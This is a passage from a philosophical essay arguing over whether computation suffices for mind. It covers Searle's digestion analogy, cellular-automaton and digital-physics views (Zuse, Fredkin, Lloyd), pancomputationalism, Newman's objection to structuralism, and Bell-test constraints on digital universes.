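They also reply to Piccinini that, even if computation belongs to mechanisms, somebody still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the mechanism ends and how to map it onto a computation, and the physical facts don't settle these choices. They think consciousness depends on metabolism and self-organisation rather than on abstract computation.

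### Do the symbols need us?

People choose symbols, just as a cartographer chooses to draw a contour line at 500 metres although no such line exists on the hill. But which parts of the hill are above 500 metres doesn't depend on the cartographer, and neither does the way rain runs down from them. To conclude from our choice of symbols that nothing is computed without us, Lerchner needs to show that the grouping of physical states exists only in the mapmaker's mind.

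His main example is a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. This is a real physical event, but it changes nothing on the computational map because both voltages count as the same symbol. He infers that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the physics. But descriptions in physics often ignore small differences. Many different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, for example, and gases had temperatures before there were people to describe them. In a working circuit, the mapmaker can ignore the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts because the next gate gives practically the same output for both.

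Living cells provide a case that no mapmaker designed. They make proteins by reading RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, three units at a time. Most of the 64 possible triplets specify one of twenty amino acids. Two physically different triplets, UUU and UUC, both specify phenylalanine. The triplets therefore form a finite alphabet in which different physical states count as the same, with a rule for what each triplet does. This system existed for billions of years before anybody had the concept of a symbol. Lerchner regards the whole living organism as the mapmaker, so he might say that the cell does the grouping. But in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA consisting only of U to an extract of broken-up bacteria, and the extract produced chains of phenylalanine with no living cell present. The two biochemists had discovered an existing relation between UUU and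 phenylalanine, not assigned one.

If someone declines to call this computing because the triplets don't mean anything to anybody, that may be a reasonable use of the word, but then Lerchner's conclusion is about how to use the word. Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, defines computation by which states lead to which, and doesn't require the states to mean anything. If "computation" has to include meaning, they can restate their view as the claim that the right causal pattern is sufficient for consciousness. Lerchner's argument about the mapmaker doesn't address that claim.

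Another of Lerchner's examples has the same weakness. He describes a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages, which could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. He uses it to argue, against Piccinini, that the mechanism doesn't determine the computation. But a program that sorts numbers does the same thing whether they are pitches or prices. Only what the numbers represent changes, and Piccinini deliberately left that out of his definition. Lerchner also suggests that the sequence would be noise if we divided the voltages differently. This is more relevant, but it shows at most that the device has several descriptions, some of them useless, and Kanai and Ma's conditions would exclude many of those.

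Lerchner also argues that what a computer's symbols stand for has no causal effect, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold and never because something hurts. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. If pain can still have effects in a brain because it is somehow part of what the neurons are doing, a computationalist can say the same about the gates. Lerchner would reply that the brain's physical constitution makes the difference. He may be right, but his arguments about symbols and mapmakers don't show that.

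Searle was more careful about how far this kind of argument goes. He wrote that we could no doubt find a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as the running of vi, a text editor on his computer. He insisted only that the pattern wouldn't be a computation until somebody interpreted it, and that it would have no causal powers beyond those of the neurons. A computationalist can accept both claims. Her view requires the pattern to exist, and she can agree that it acts only through whatever carries it, since a program on a chip has no powers beyond those of the chip. Searle still denies that such a pattern could be enough for thirst or pain, but his reason can no longer be that the pattern's existence depends on an observer.

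## The universe as a cellular automaton and the stomach as a computation

Searle eventually conceded that a physical object can contain a pattern of events with the same form as a running program, whether or not anybody interprets it. Some physicists and computer scientists go much further and hold that physical objects consist of such patterns. If they are right, a real stomach is itself a computation, and Searle can't dismiss a simulated stomach for being only a computation. To assess this computational-matter reply, we need to know what it could mean for a stomach to be a computation.

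### Hats in a classroom

The best-known proposals of this kind use cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At each step, all the cells update together by the same rule, which determines each cell's next state only from the current states of nearby cells and, often, its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of the front row of a classroom. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her is wearing one now. If neither is, hats are out of fashion, and if both are, hats have become too popular. Suppose that nine students sit in the row and only the middle one wears a hat to the first class. With 1 for a hat and 0 for a bare head, the next few classes look like this:

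| Class | Row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 000010000 |
| 2 | 000101000 |
| 3 | 001000100 |
| 4 | 010101010 |
| 5 | 100000001 |

In a longer row, over more classes, the hats form triangles nested inside larger triangles, although the rule mentions only a student's two neighbours.

If a cell has two states and its next state depends on the current states of itself and its two neighbours, there are eight possible neighbourhoods and therefore $2^8 = 256$ rules. The hat rule is number 90 on the standard list. Rule 110 produces patterns that keep their shape as they travel along the row, so they can carry information. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row and enough room and time, it can carry out any computation a computer can.

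### Particles as patterns

A pattern that travels across a grid and keeps its shape is a little like a particle. In *Calculating Space*, Konrad Zuse (1969) suggested that actual particles might be patterns of this sort. Zuse, a German engineer who had completed a working programmable computer in 1941, wanted to know whether automata theory could contribute more to physics than faster arithmetic.

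Zuse tried out several rules with pen and paper. In one of them, the points of a grid hold arrows, and an arrow by itself moves one place forward at each step. If an arrow pointing right meets an arrow pointing up, each moves one place in its own direction and then they swap directions, so they meet again at the next point along the diagonal. The pair keeps travelling diagonally until something disturbs it, and he called it a digital particle. It moves only in the sense that the states of the grid points change, while the points themselves stay where they are.

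Zuse didn't claim to have found the rule for our world. He noticed that under this rule every particle would eventually become a stationary, indestructible knot of arrows, so it was of little use as a model of the universe. He also knew that a grid has preferred directions, which space doesn't appear to have.

Edward Fredkin made a more general case in *Finite Nature*. Scientists once thought that matter, electric charge and light were continuous, but each turned out to come in units. Fredkin proposed that everything else, including space and time, will also turn out to be discrete, so that any finite region has only a finite number of possible states. If so, he argued, some kind of cellular automaton underlies physics. Its cells might be as small as $10^{-33}$ centimetres across, in which case an electron would be spread over more than $10^{60}$ bits.

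Fredkin thought that a particle's momentum is information that something has to represent, so the right kind of microscope would show us its digits. He also inferred that the basic process of physics must be universal in the same sense as Rule 110, because the laws of physics allow people to build universal computers.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram likewise argued that a simple rule underlies physics. His later work replaces the fixed grid with a network that the rule keeps rewriting. The physicist John Wheeler used the slogan "it from bit" for a different claim, that every physical thing derives its existence from the answers to yes-or-no questions that observers put to nature. This claim makes information more fundamental than matter but doesn't require space to be made of cells, and many people who like the slogan don't believe that space is.

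### Ten to the hundred and twentieth operations

The quantum version of the idea requires no grid and no new physics. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd starts by observing that every physical system has a state that changes. A nuclear spin that can point up or down can store a bit, and flipping the spin flips the bit. He then asks how many such operations the universe could have performed so far.

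Flipping a bit requires energy, and a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin limits how fast it can happen. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. To apply this to the universe, Lloyd multiplied the energy density of matter, $\rho c^2$, by the volume from which light has had time to reach us, roughly $(ct)^3$. Dividing by $\hbar$ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe $t$ gives the total:

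$$\frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}.$$

The number of bits comes from the greatest entropy the universe could have, which it would reach if all its matter turned into radiation. This is about the three-quarter power of the number of operations, or $10^{90}$. For comparison, Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all human computers up to that time had performed around $10^{31}$ operations.

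Lloyd offers three readings of these figures. They are an upper limit on how much computing anyone could have done with all the matter in the universe, a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe, and, if one chooses to regard the universe as a computer, a measure of the computation it has carried out. Only the third reading is controversial, and Lloyd qualifies it. He says that most of the universe, to the extent that it is computing anything, is "'computing' its own dynamical evolution", and that only a small part of it does conventional digital computing.

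The same limit applies to food. A kilogram of pizza has an energy of $mc^2$, or about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so it can perform up to about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second, as can a kilogram of granite. The body gets roughly ten million joules from a kilogram of pizza, about a ten-billionth of the total, so the figure is practically the same whether somebody eats the pizza or not. In Lloyd's sense the pizza computes either way, so we can't use his count to distinguish digestion from anything else that might happen to the pizza.

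### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that the world is computational may mean that a computer could simulate any physical process, that living things compute, or that physical things consist of computation. These claims need different evidence, and only the last would support the computational-matter reply.

The claim that computers can simulate physics is the least surprising. *Appearance and Reality* calls it the strong Church/Turing thesis, which says that computation can simulate almost everything in the universe. Mark O'Brien, whose argument the blog Conscious Entities discusses, combines this thesis with naturalism, the view that the world ultimately consists of physical processes, and concludes that a computer could in principle be conscious. He tells the blog's author that his imagined simulation leaves nothing out, since it at least represents every feature of the person.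 But a simulation can represent every peptide bond in a pizza without breaking any of them. If physics is computable, a simulated O'Brien would say everything the real one says, but Searle had already granted that a machine without a mind could do that.

Fredkin's hypothesis implies that physics is computable or, as he puts it, that what cannot be programmed cannot be physics. But the computability of physics doesn't imply his hypothesis. An engineer can compute a cannonball's path to any number of decimal places even if space is continuous and the ball is made only of iron.

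Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends the claim that living things compute. Closer to Truth's *Agüera y Arcas’s Computational Functionalism* quotes the statement in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that "everything alive is a computer". *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an article he adapted from the book, maintains that DNA is literally a program. When the next three units of the sequence are CGA, a cell adds the amino acid arginine to the protein it is building. Ribosomes build the proteins, and he regards each of the 300 quintillion or so ribosomes in a human body as a tiny computer, though a noisy one.

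His main argument comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. Von Neumann's answer was a tape of instructions, a machine that builds whatever the tape describes, and another that copies the tape. The tape must also describe both machines. In the interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas told April Cashin-Garbutt that the building machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so anything that replicates in this way has to compute. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In cells, ribosomes do the building and the enzyme DNA polymerase does the copying.

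In 1994 programmers got von Neumann's replicator to run as a cellular automaton on an ordinary computer. Its body had 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and it took 63 billion steps to produce a working clone. It really copied itself, just as a simulated calculator really adds, because the grid ended up with two patterns of the same kind where it had contained one. But unlike a bacterium, it took in no food and used up no material in making its offspring, because it only had to make a pattern.

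Agüera y Arcas's argument about replication doesn't require physical things to consist of computation. He told Cashin-Garbutt that the laws of physics "allow for computation", which is a much weaker claim, since the laws could make computation possible even if physical things didn't consist of it.

### Does an enzyme compute?

If life computes, does a stomach compute when it digests? Part of what it does looks like computing. When protein arrives, cells in the stomach wall release the hormone gastrin, which increases acid secretion. When the contents become acidic enough, other cells release a different hormone, which reduces acid secretion. This control depends on which signal leads to which response, and something other than hormones could carry the signals, as in the Dutch gut machine.

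Breaking a peptide bond is a harder case, because enzymes do follow something like rules. Pepsin, for instance, tends to cut protein chains next to certain amino acids, such as phenylalanine. One could write this as an instruction for editing a string of letters, and researchers have built computers that work in much this way. In 2001 Ehud Shapiro's group at the Weizmann Institute made a small automaton out of DNA and enzymes. One enzyme cut its way along a strand of DNA, and each cut left an end whose sequence recorded the machine's current state. The final state showed, for example, whether the strand had contained an even number of a particular symbol.

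So cutting a molecule can be a step in a computation. In Shapiro's machine, each cut determined what happened next, and the result was an answer that a silicon chip could also have produced. The protein in cheese resembles a message mainly in the order of its amino acids, and digestion destroys that order. The body gets the amino acids, and its cells put them together in other orders. It would get the same nourishment if the enzymes had made the same cuts in a different sequence. Even if we call the cutting a computation, it is digestion because of what happens to the protein.

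Agüera y Arcas's definition of a function, which Closer to Truth quotes, leads to the same result. He counts two functions as equivalent if they give indistinguishable outputs for the same inputs. A human gut and the Dutch machine both take in protein and break it down into short chains and amino acids, so to that extent they perform the same function. A laptop running a model of a stomach takes in and puts out numbers, and it would not break down food put into it.

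Fredkin makes a similar point about designs and products. A floppy disk can hold the complete design of a memory chip, but nobody can grow more chips by soaking the disk in a nutrient solution. The design has to go to a chip foundry, just as a seed needs soil, rain and sunshine. Similarly, a computer can store the gene for pepsin and correctly work out the protein that a ribosome would build from it, but breaking down the protein in cheese takes an actual pepsin molecule.

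If any lawful change of state counts as computing, then breaking a chemical bond is computing, but so are rusting and raining, and computing no longer has any special connection with life. Paul Schweizer points out that we can describe a stomach as carrying out formal procedures because it has inputs and internal states, but he says the same of a hurricane and a lecture stand. The previous section's replies to Searle's wall exclude most of these descriptions. To say that breaking a bond is literally a computation, one would have to hold that the bond itself consists of computation.

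### The reply in four steps

Suppose, then, that Zuse and Fredkin were right. The computational-matter reply goes as follows:

1. Every physical thing is a computation, so a real stomach is a computation.
2. A simulated stomach is also a computation.
3. So a real stomach and a simulated stomach do not differ in kind.
4. So a simulated stomach digests, just as a real one does.

The third step is true if it means only that both are computations. But the fourth doesn't follow from it, because two computations can differ as much as two chemical reactions can. Fermentation and rusting are both chemical reactions, but rusting doesn't produce alcohol. Similarly, sorting a list of names and finding a square root are both computations, but they produce different results.

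The mistake is easier to see if we replace "computation" with "physical thing". A real stomach is a physical thing, and so is a computer running a model of a stomach, but it doesn't follow that the computer digests. If every physical thing is a computation, then "computation" applies as widely as "physical thing", and the argument fails with either term. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, which restates Lloyd's case for calling the universe a computer, compares the laws of physics to an operating system. On that comparison, stomachs and laptops share an operating system but need not run the same program.

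A better defence of the last step would be that computations are a special case, because simulating a computation carries it out. A simulation of addition really does add, even though a simulation of fermentation makes no beer. Fredkin observes that a Macintosh with slightly more disk memory than the fastest supercomputer could simulate that supercomputer exactly, though slowly, and would eventually work out everything it did. So if digestion is a computation, it may seem that simulated digestion is real digestion.

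This argument is stronger, but the Macintosh doesn't take on every property of the supercomputer it simulates. It gets the same answers, but it is slower and gives off less heat. If the world is an automaton, these are also differences between the computations in the cells that make up the two machines. So even if everything is computation, a simulation may keep some properties of a thing and lose others. Looking at a world that really is an automaton helps show whether digestion is one of the properties a simulation keeps.

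### Two regions of one world

The world in this thought experiment consists entirely of a cellular automaton. Each cell is blank, a unit, a bond, an enzyme, black or white. A protein is a row of units (o) joined by bonds (-), such as o-o-o-o-o. At each step, an enzyme moves one cell to the right, and a bond becomes blank if an enzyme was directly above it at the previous step. Units and all other bonds stay as they are. Black and white cells can act as logic gates, and enzymes don't affect them.

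Region D contains this protein, with an enzyme above its left end. The enzyme travels along the protein and cuts one bond every two steps. Region C contains a small computer that somebody has built out of black and white cells. Three of these cells store the number of bonds in D as a binary number, with black for 1 and white for 0. The other cells act as gates that repeatedly subtract 1 until they reach 0. Each subtraction takes the gates more than two steps, so C runs more slowly than D. If one tick is the time that each region needs for one change, the two regions develop like this:

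| Tick | Protein in D | Bonds in D | Memory in C | Number encoded in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | o-o-o-o-o | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | o o-o-o-o | 3 | 011 | 3 |
| 2 | o o o-o-o | 2 | 010 | 2 |
| 3 | o o o o-o | 1 | 001 | 1 |
| 4 | o o o o o | 0 | 000 | 0 |

Let $n_t$ be the number of bonds in D after $t$ ticks, or the number that C's memory encodes. Until it reaches zero, both regions obey the same coarse equation:

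$$n_{t+1} = n_t - 1.$$

(Real enzymes working at their maximum rate obey an equation like this.)

Both regions consist of the same kind of cells following the same rule. Everything in this world is a computation, so the first three steps of the reply are true of it. Yet four bonds broke in D and none in C, because C never contained a bond. A creature in this world that grows by collecting loose units and adding them to its body would find five units in D, but it would starve in C, where it would find only black and white cells.

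Searle's opponent might object that C is too crude because it tracks only a number. The builders could replace it with a computer that records the state of every cell in D, using two black or white cells for each. The code is 00 for blank, 01 for a unit, 10 for a bond and 11 for an enzyme. D has two rows of nine cells, so the record needs 36 memory cells, which the computer updates by following the world's own rule. The record of the protein's first three cells is 01 10 01, and it changes to 01 00 01 when the enzyme cuts the first bond.

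The simulation of D is now perfect, but in C one black cell turned white. We can check this by putting an enzyme from D directly above the cells that encode a bond. Nothing happens to them, because the rule makes enzymes cut bonds and there is no bond below. The hungry creature would also be no better off.

So the real stomach and the simulated one still differ, because the first is a base-level computation and the second is an encoded one. The base level is the most fundamental level of a world, on which anything simulated in that world depends. In D, a bond is a base-level state of a cell, while in C the builders encode it using other states. Fredkin himself says that a computer simulating the flow of air in a wind tunnel isn't made of that air, and he would presumably say the same of a computer simulating protein.

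The encoded enzyme does cut the encoded bond, and an encoded creature could grow on the encoded units, but this is the same case as the woman who eats a simulated pizza. Her stomach digests by the standards of her world, not ours, whatever our own pizzas consist of. Even if D's world were itself a simulation in some deeper world, C would still be a simulation inside D's world, and the creature that went looking for food there would still starve.

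### What becomes of Searle's objection

The computational-matter reply therefore fails to show that simulated stomachs digest. Searle, however, treated computation as an abstract process that happens to run on machines, and contrasted it with physical processes such as digestion. If matter really is computational, the reply does show that this contrast is false. In the automaton world, the breaking of a bond in D is a step in a computation, and it is as physical as anything in that world can be. This step also doesn't depend on an observer. Fredkin notes that the cells go through the same changes whether we call their states "1, 2 and 3" or "a, b and c".

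Suppose that region D also contains a thirsty woman. Her thirst must be a computation, since her world contains nothing else. She would therefore be wrong to argue that a machine couldn't be thirsty because it only computes. If we lived in such a world, we would be wrong to argue this too. Some computation would be sufficient for thirst there, so computationalism would be true in that very broad sense.

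But a biological naturalist in that world could accept all of this and still say that the computation that matters is the one living tissue carries out at the base level. She could say that an encoded copy of the woman lacks thirst for the same reason that an encoded protein lacks bonds. Searle denied that running the right program is enough for a mind, whatever machine runs it. The woman in D and her encoded copy in C can share a program even though different things are happening in their cells, so he too could hold that only the woman is thirsty.

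Computationalists would reply that thirst is like the number $n$, which fell from 4 to 0 in both regions, and not like the bonds, which broke in only one. This is the same disagreement over coarse-graining, except that it now concerns two computations instead of a computation and a piece of matter. Even if every physical thing is a computation, and the woman and her copy consist of the same kind of cells, both sides still have to say which computation makes someone thirsty and whether an encoded version of it is enough.

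## What "computation all the way down" commits a theorist to

The automaton world left open what its cells are and what makes them follow the rule. Anyone who says our own world is computation all the way down has to answer both questions. One possibility is that our world runs on a computer in a deeper world, which runs on a computer in a still deeper one, and so on without end. Another is that there is a base level made only of computation, with nothing beneath it. A more modest possibility is that the base level is physical in the ordinary sense, and that we can describe what happens there and at every level above it as computation.

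### A computer under every computer

If physical processes are computations, what hardware do they run on? The blog Critique of Pure Interest (2015) calls this the platform problem. A theorist who believes in an endless series of computers answers, at every level, that the hardware is another computer.

There is no obvious contradiction in this, but it seems to leave something out. Suppose a house gets its electricity from the house next door, which gets it from the next house, and so on along an endless street. We can explain why any particular house has electricity, but not why there is any in the street at all. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* answers a similar complaint by saying that once we have explained every member of a collection, we have explained the whole. If he is right, the endless series is possible, but that gives us no reason to believe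 it exists.

The series would also need a great deal of computing power. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, on a grid of points in a box a few femtometres wide (1 femtometre is $10^{-15}$ metres). *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) estimates that the computing power needed grows roughly as $L^5/b^6$, where $L$ is the width of the box and $b$ is the distance between neighbouring points. Halving that distance multiplies the computing power needed by 64. Widening the box from 5 femtometres to 10 centimetres, enough to hold a small stomach, multiplies it by about $3 \times 10^{66}$.

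Floridi (2009), in *Against digital ontology*, raises a related worry about Lloyd's universe, which needs $10^{90}$ bits but has only about $10^{80}$ elementary particles, and so seems to run out of memory. This isn't a strong objection to Lloyd, because a particle can carry more than one bit, and a universe that computes its own evolution doesn't have to store a second copy of itself. A computer in a deeper world would have to store that copy, so unless it took shortcuts, it would need at least as many states as our universe has. The computer beneath it would need at least as many states as it does. The deeper worlds might have different laws and plenty of room, though, so this doesn't refute the series either.

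### Bits with nothing beneath them

Suppose instead that the series stops at a computation that no other computer runs. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers distinguishes a pure "it-from-bit" hypothesis, where bits are fundamental, from "it-from-bit-from-it", where something more basic grounds the bits. Only the pure hypothesis makes the world computational all the way down.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a blog post about *Reality+*, reports that Chalmers admits nobody has ever come across a pure bit. A bit in an ordinary computer is a state of a transistor, which has parts of its own, and the bits in a quantum computer are typically the spins of particles that have many other properties. In his essay on *The Matrix*, Chalmers considers the worry that a pure bit would be a bare difference between two states, with nothing for the states to be states of. He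 doesn't completely rule out a universe of pure bits, but his argument that tables in a simulation are real works equally well if the bits rest on something else.

Piccinini and Anderson, in *Ontic Pancomputationalism*, define the view that computation is fundamental as the claim that every physical system performs one fundamental computation, which is all there is to the system's nature. Piccinini describes the main difficulty in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the universe is a cellular automaton and its cells are concrete, we can ask what sort of things they are, and the answer will presumably be about physics rather than computation. If the cells aren't concrete, the obvious alternative is that they are abstract, like numbers. This would be a modern form of the Pythagorean doctrine that everything is number, and it is hard to see how numbers could push anything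 or look red. Jaeger, in *The universe is not made of information*, argues similarly that there is no information without physical objects to encode it. *An Itsy Bitsy Universe*, in Philosophy Now, also objects that bits need some kind of stuff.

These critics are right that an abstract pattern can't cut a peptide bond. But a defender could say that the basic bits are concrete, that they exist at particular places and times and affect one another, and that there is nothing more to say about them. Physicists treat electric charge in much the same way, describing what it does without being expected to say what else it is. On this defence, though, a basic bit looks very much like a basic physical state with only two values. Calling the world computational would then mean that physics is discrete and follows a computable rule, which is interesting but doesn't imply that software came before hardware.

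Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, rejects the view for a different reason. The same computation can run on different hardware, so if computation fixed all the physical facts, a simulation of a thing would be identical to the thing itself, which he considers absurd. A defender can avoid this conclusion for stomachs, because encoded and base-level bonds play different parts in the automaton world's computation. It is harder to avoid for a whole universe. If one universe has nothing beneath it and another with exactly the same structure runs on a computer, a believer in pure bits can distinguish them only by what lies outside or beneath them, and may have to accept that they are otherwise the same.

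### A universe with two states

Even if pure bits are possible, a description of their behaviour may tell us very little about the world. Imagine a universe that is always in state A or state B and follows this rule:

$$A \to B, \qquad B \to A.$$

A logic gate that reverses its input and receives its own output back would alternate between two states. So would a lamp that flashes on and off, or a headache that comes and goes. The rule for switching states gives the complete computation, but we can't tell from it whether the universe contains light or pain.

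The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, made a more damaging objection. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman answered that if we know only that some relation or other has a certain pattern, we know almost nothing. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs, however arbitrary. Let $a$ be a shoe, let $b$ be the Eiffel Tower, and define

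$$R = \{(a,b),\ (b,a)\}.$$

$R$ leads from the shoe to the tower and from the tower to the shoe, which is the pattern of the two-state universe. So "there are two things and a relation that leads from each to the other" is true of the shoe and the tower, and of any other two things. The same construction works for larger patterns. If a theory's only claim is that the universe's $10^{90}$ parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, any $10^{90}$ things will satisfy it, so we learn from it only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

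Putnam's argument about the rock used a similar freedom, since he could group the rock's states however he liked. Structuralists, who think physics describes only structure, can therefore borrow the answer to Putnam and say that the relation has to be causal. The shoe doesn't turn into the tower and wouldn't under any other conditions. As SelfAwarePatterns reports, Chalmers requires the structures in a scientific theory to be causal and to cover what would have happened as well as what did, as he does for a computation.

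This answer gets rid of the shoe but not the lamp or the headache. It also requires "causes" to mean something beyond structure. If it only means some relation with the same pattern as causation, Newman can choose another arbitrary set of pairs. SelfAwarePatterns doubts Chalmers's answer for a related reason, that causation is arguably itself a relation. A structuralist can reply that she takes causation as basic and doesn't define it by its pattern. That seems reasonable, but she then has to give up the claim that the world is nothing but pattern.

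Another answer connects the structure to experience. Chalmers says that photons are whatever plays the role of photons, and part of that role is to cause our experiences of light. The shoe and the tower don't cause those experiences. But a computationalist has to be careful with this answer, because she hopes to explain experience in terms of structure, and here experience helps give the structure its content.

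A bolder structuralist denies that anything is missing. Ontic structural realists hold that relations are all there is, which best fits the idea that the world is nothing but bits. Epistemic structural realists hold only that relations are all we can know, which leaves room for something beneath the bits. To answer Newman's objection, the ontic realist still has to mean particular relations that the world really contains, because any objects can be grouped into arbitrary pairs.

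### Could experience fill the gap?

Russell suggested looking for the missing content in our own experience. Physics describes what matter does, but we also know what some part of the world is like from the inside, because our experiences are part of it. Perhaps all matter has such a nature, and experience, or something simpler that gives rise to it, fills the roles that physics describes. Philosophers now call this view Russellian monism. In the two-state universe, for example, A and B might be two feelings that alternate.

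The proposal gives experience a place in nature without adding new forces, and it lets Russellians agree with physicists about everything matter does. Its best-known difficulty is that it doesn't explain how the tiny feelings of particles could combine into one person's headache. The argument for it also has a gap. Newman's objection gives us reason to think that structure leaves something out, but what it leaves out could be something nobody has ever been acquainted with.

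If the proposal is right, consciousness differs from digestion, but not in the way a computationalist needs. Digestion does not depend on what fills the role of pepsin at the base level, because food breaks down as long as something there cuts peptide bonds. But a Russellian can say that thirst depends on both the roles and what fills them. A perfect base-level copy of a woman's structure would then digest her dinner but might not feel her thirst. The computationalist claims the reverse, that a copy of the structure would feel thirst but would not digest anything.

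A Russellian who says this has to address the case of Joe, whose neurons engineers gradually replace. If different fillers could play the same roles, his experiences could change completely while he went on making the same reports. The Russellian might posit a law of nature that ties the fillers to the organisation and so prevents this. Computationalists could then be right about which systems are conscious in our world, even though computation wouldn't be the whole nature of an experience.

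### Smooth, grainy or neither

The modest view, that a physical base merely fits a computational description, avoids most of these problems because it leaves open what the base is made of. Such descriptions vary in strength, and Anderson and Piccinini (2017), in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, distinguish them by how tightly they restrict the way we may interpret a system's physical states and their changes. But a stomach can fit such a description without consisting of computation, just as a cannonball can.

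Floridi thinks that people move too easily from the claim that the universe can be modelled digitally to the claim that it is digital in itself. The first is a matter for physics and mathematics, but he argues that the second answers a badly formed question. He supports this with a story about archangels. Michael can cut reality with an infinitely thin sword. If the sword always hits something, reality is continuous, and if it sometimes passes through a gap, reality is discrete. Gabriel then converts whatever Michael finds into a smooth signal, as a music player turns a digital file into sound. Raphael, who stands for us, receives only the signal. However finely he analyses it, he can't tell whether its source was continuous or discrete.

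This shows only that Raphael can't know the answer. Floridi brings in Uriel to show that there may be no answer, because the same reality can appear digital or analogue depending on how somebody observes it. For example, a traffic light has three colours for a driver, but an engineer may want to record its wavelength on a numerical scale. Floridi concludes that digital and analogue are features of how we describe the world. He prefers to say that reality consists of structures, which are neither digital nor analogue.

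Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, reject this conclusion, and the traffic light doesn't seem enough to establish it. The driver's three colours leave out most of what the light is doing, and the usefulness of that description doesn't settle whether the wavelengths themselves come in steps. The story also assumes that Gabriel's conversion leaves no trace of the original. Floridi says, plausibly, that no experiment is likely to rule out a digital world altogether, because a fine enough grid can imitate a continuous world as closely as you like. But experiments may be able to rule out particular grids and rules.

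### Two detectors and a local rule

Most physicists have been unenthusiastic about digital universes. Floridi quotes Steven Weinberg, who compared Wolfram with a carpenter looking at the moon and supposing it was made of wood. The best known of the more specific objections comes from a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

Suppose a source repeatedly sends a pair of particles to two distant detectors. Each detector has two settings and always gives the result 1 or −1. Suppose also that each particle carries a fixed answer for each setting, and that neither answer depends on what happens at the other detector. Call the answers $A$ and $A'$ for one particle and $B$ and $B'$ for the other. Then

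$$AB + AB' + A'B - A'B' = A(B + B') + A'(B - B').$$

If $B$ and $B'$ are equal, the last bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. So the total is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft measured 2.42, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart.

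In a cellular automaton like Zuse's, each cell responds only to its neighbours, so an influence takes many steps to cross the grid. In the Delft experiment, the measurements ended before light could travel from one detector to the other. If nothing in the automaton travels faster than light, its particles must carry with them whatever determines their measurement results, and the average should not exceed 2.

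The argument also assumes that the choice of detector settings has nothing to do with the answers the particles carry. This assumption is necessary because experimenters can use only one setting on each detector for each pair, so they have to estimate the four averages from different pairs. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who has proposed deterministic theories beneath quantum mechanics, rejects this assumption. As Floridi explains, 't Hooft replies that in a completely deterministic universe the experimenter's decision was also fixed in advance, so she could never have measured anything else.

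't Hooft's reply needs more than determinism. It needs the measurement settings and the particles to be correlated in exactly the way that produces the quantum results. A coin toss may be completely deterministic and still have no connection with a patient's illness, which is why doctors can use one to assign patients to treatments in a trial. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues chose their settings using light that had left distant quasars billions of years earlier, and still found the quantum correlations. The universe could have been arranged in advance to produce this too, but then we would need to know why the arrangement affects Bell experiments and not medical trials. Until someone has a theory that explains this, 't Hooft's reply leaves local automata possible but gives no reason to believe in them.

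Randomness is another difficulty. If atomic decay is truly random, an endless record of decays will almost certainly be a sequence that no computer program could generate, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. Fredkin answers, in a passage Floridi quotes, that the universe is deterministic but nobody inside it could ever know enough to predict it. Our observations are consistent with this, but also with a random universe that is equally unpredictable.

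A digital physicist could also give up the local rule, or replace the automaton with a quantum computer. Lloyd's quantum version is compatible with Bell's theorem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may just restate quantum mechanics in terms of quantum bits, in which case all the evidence for it is evidence for quantum mechanics.

### A grid in the cosmic rays

If space were a grid of equally spaced points, one state of motion would be special, which conflicts with relativity. An observer moving at about 87 per cent of the speed of light relative to the grid would measure the spacing in the direction of motion as half what someone at rest would measure. Only an observer at rest relative to the grid would find the spacing equal in every direction. A grid also has axes, while space seems to be the same in all directions.

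Beane and colleagues worked out how this might show up. In units where the speed of light and Planck's reduced constant are both 1, the energy $E$ of a massless particle without a grid equals its total momentum. On their cubic grid, certain particles of this sort obey

$$\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{bE}{2}\right) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_x}{2}\right) + \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_y}{2}\right) + \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_z}{2}\right),$$

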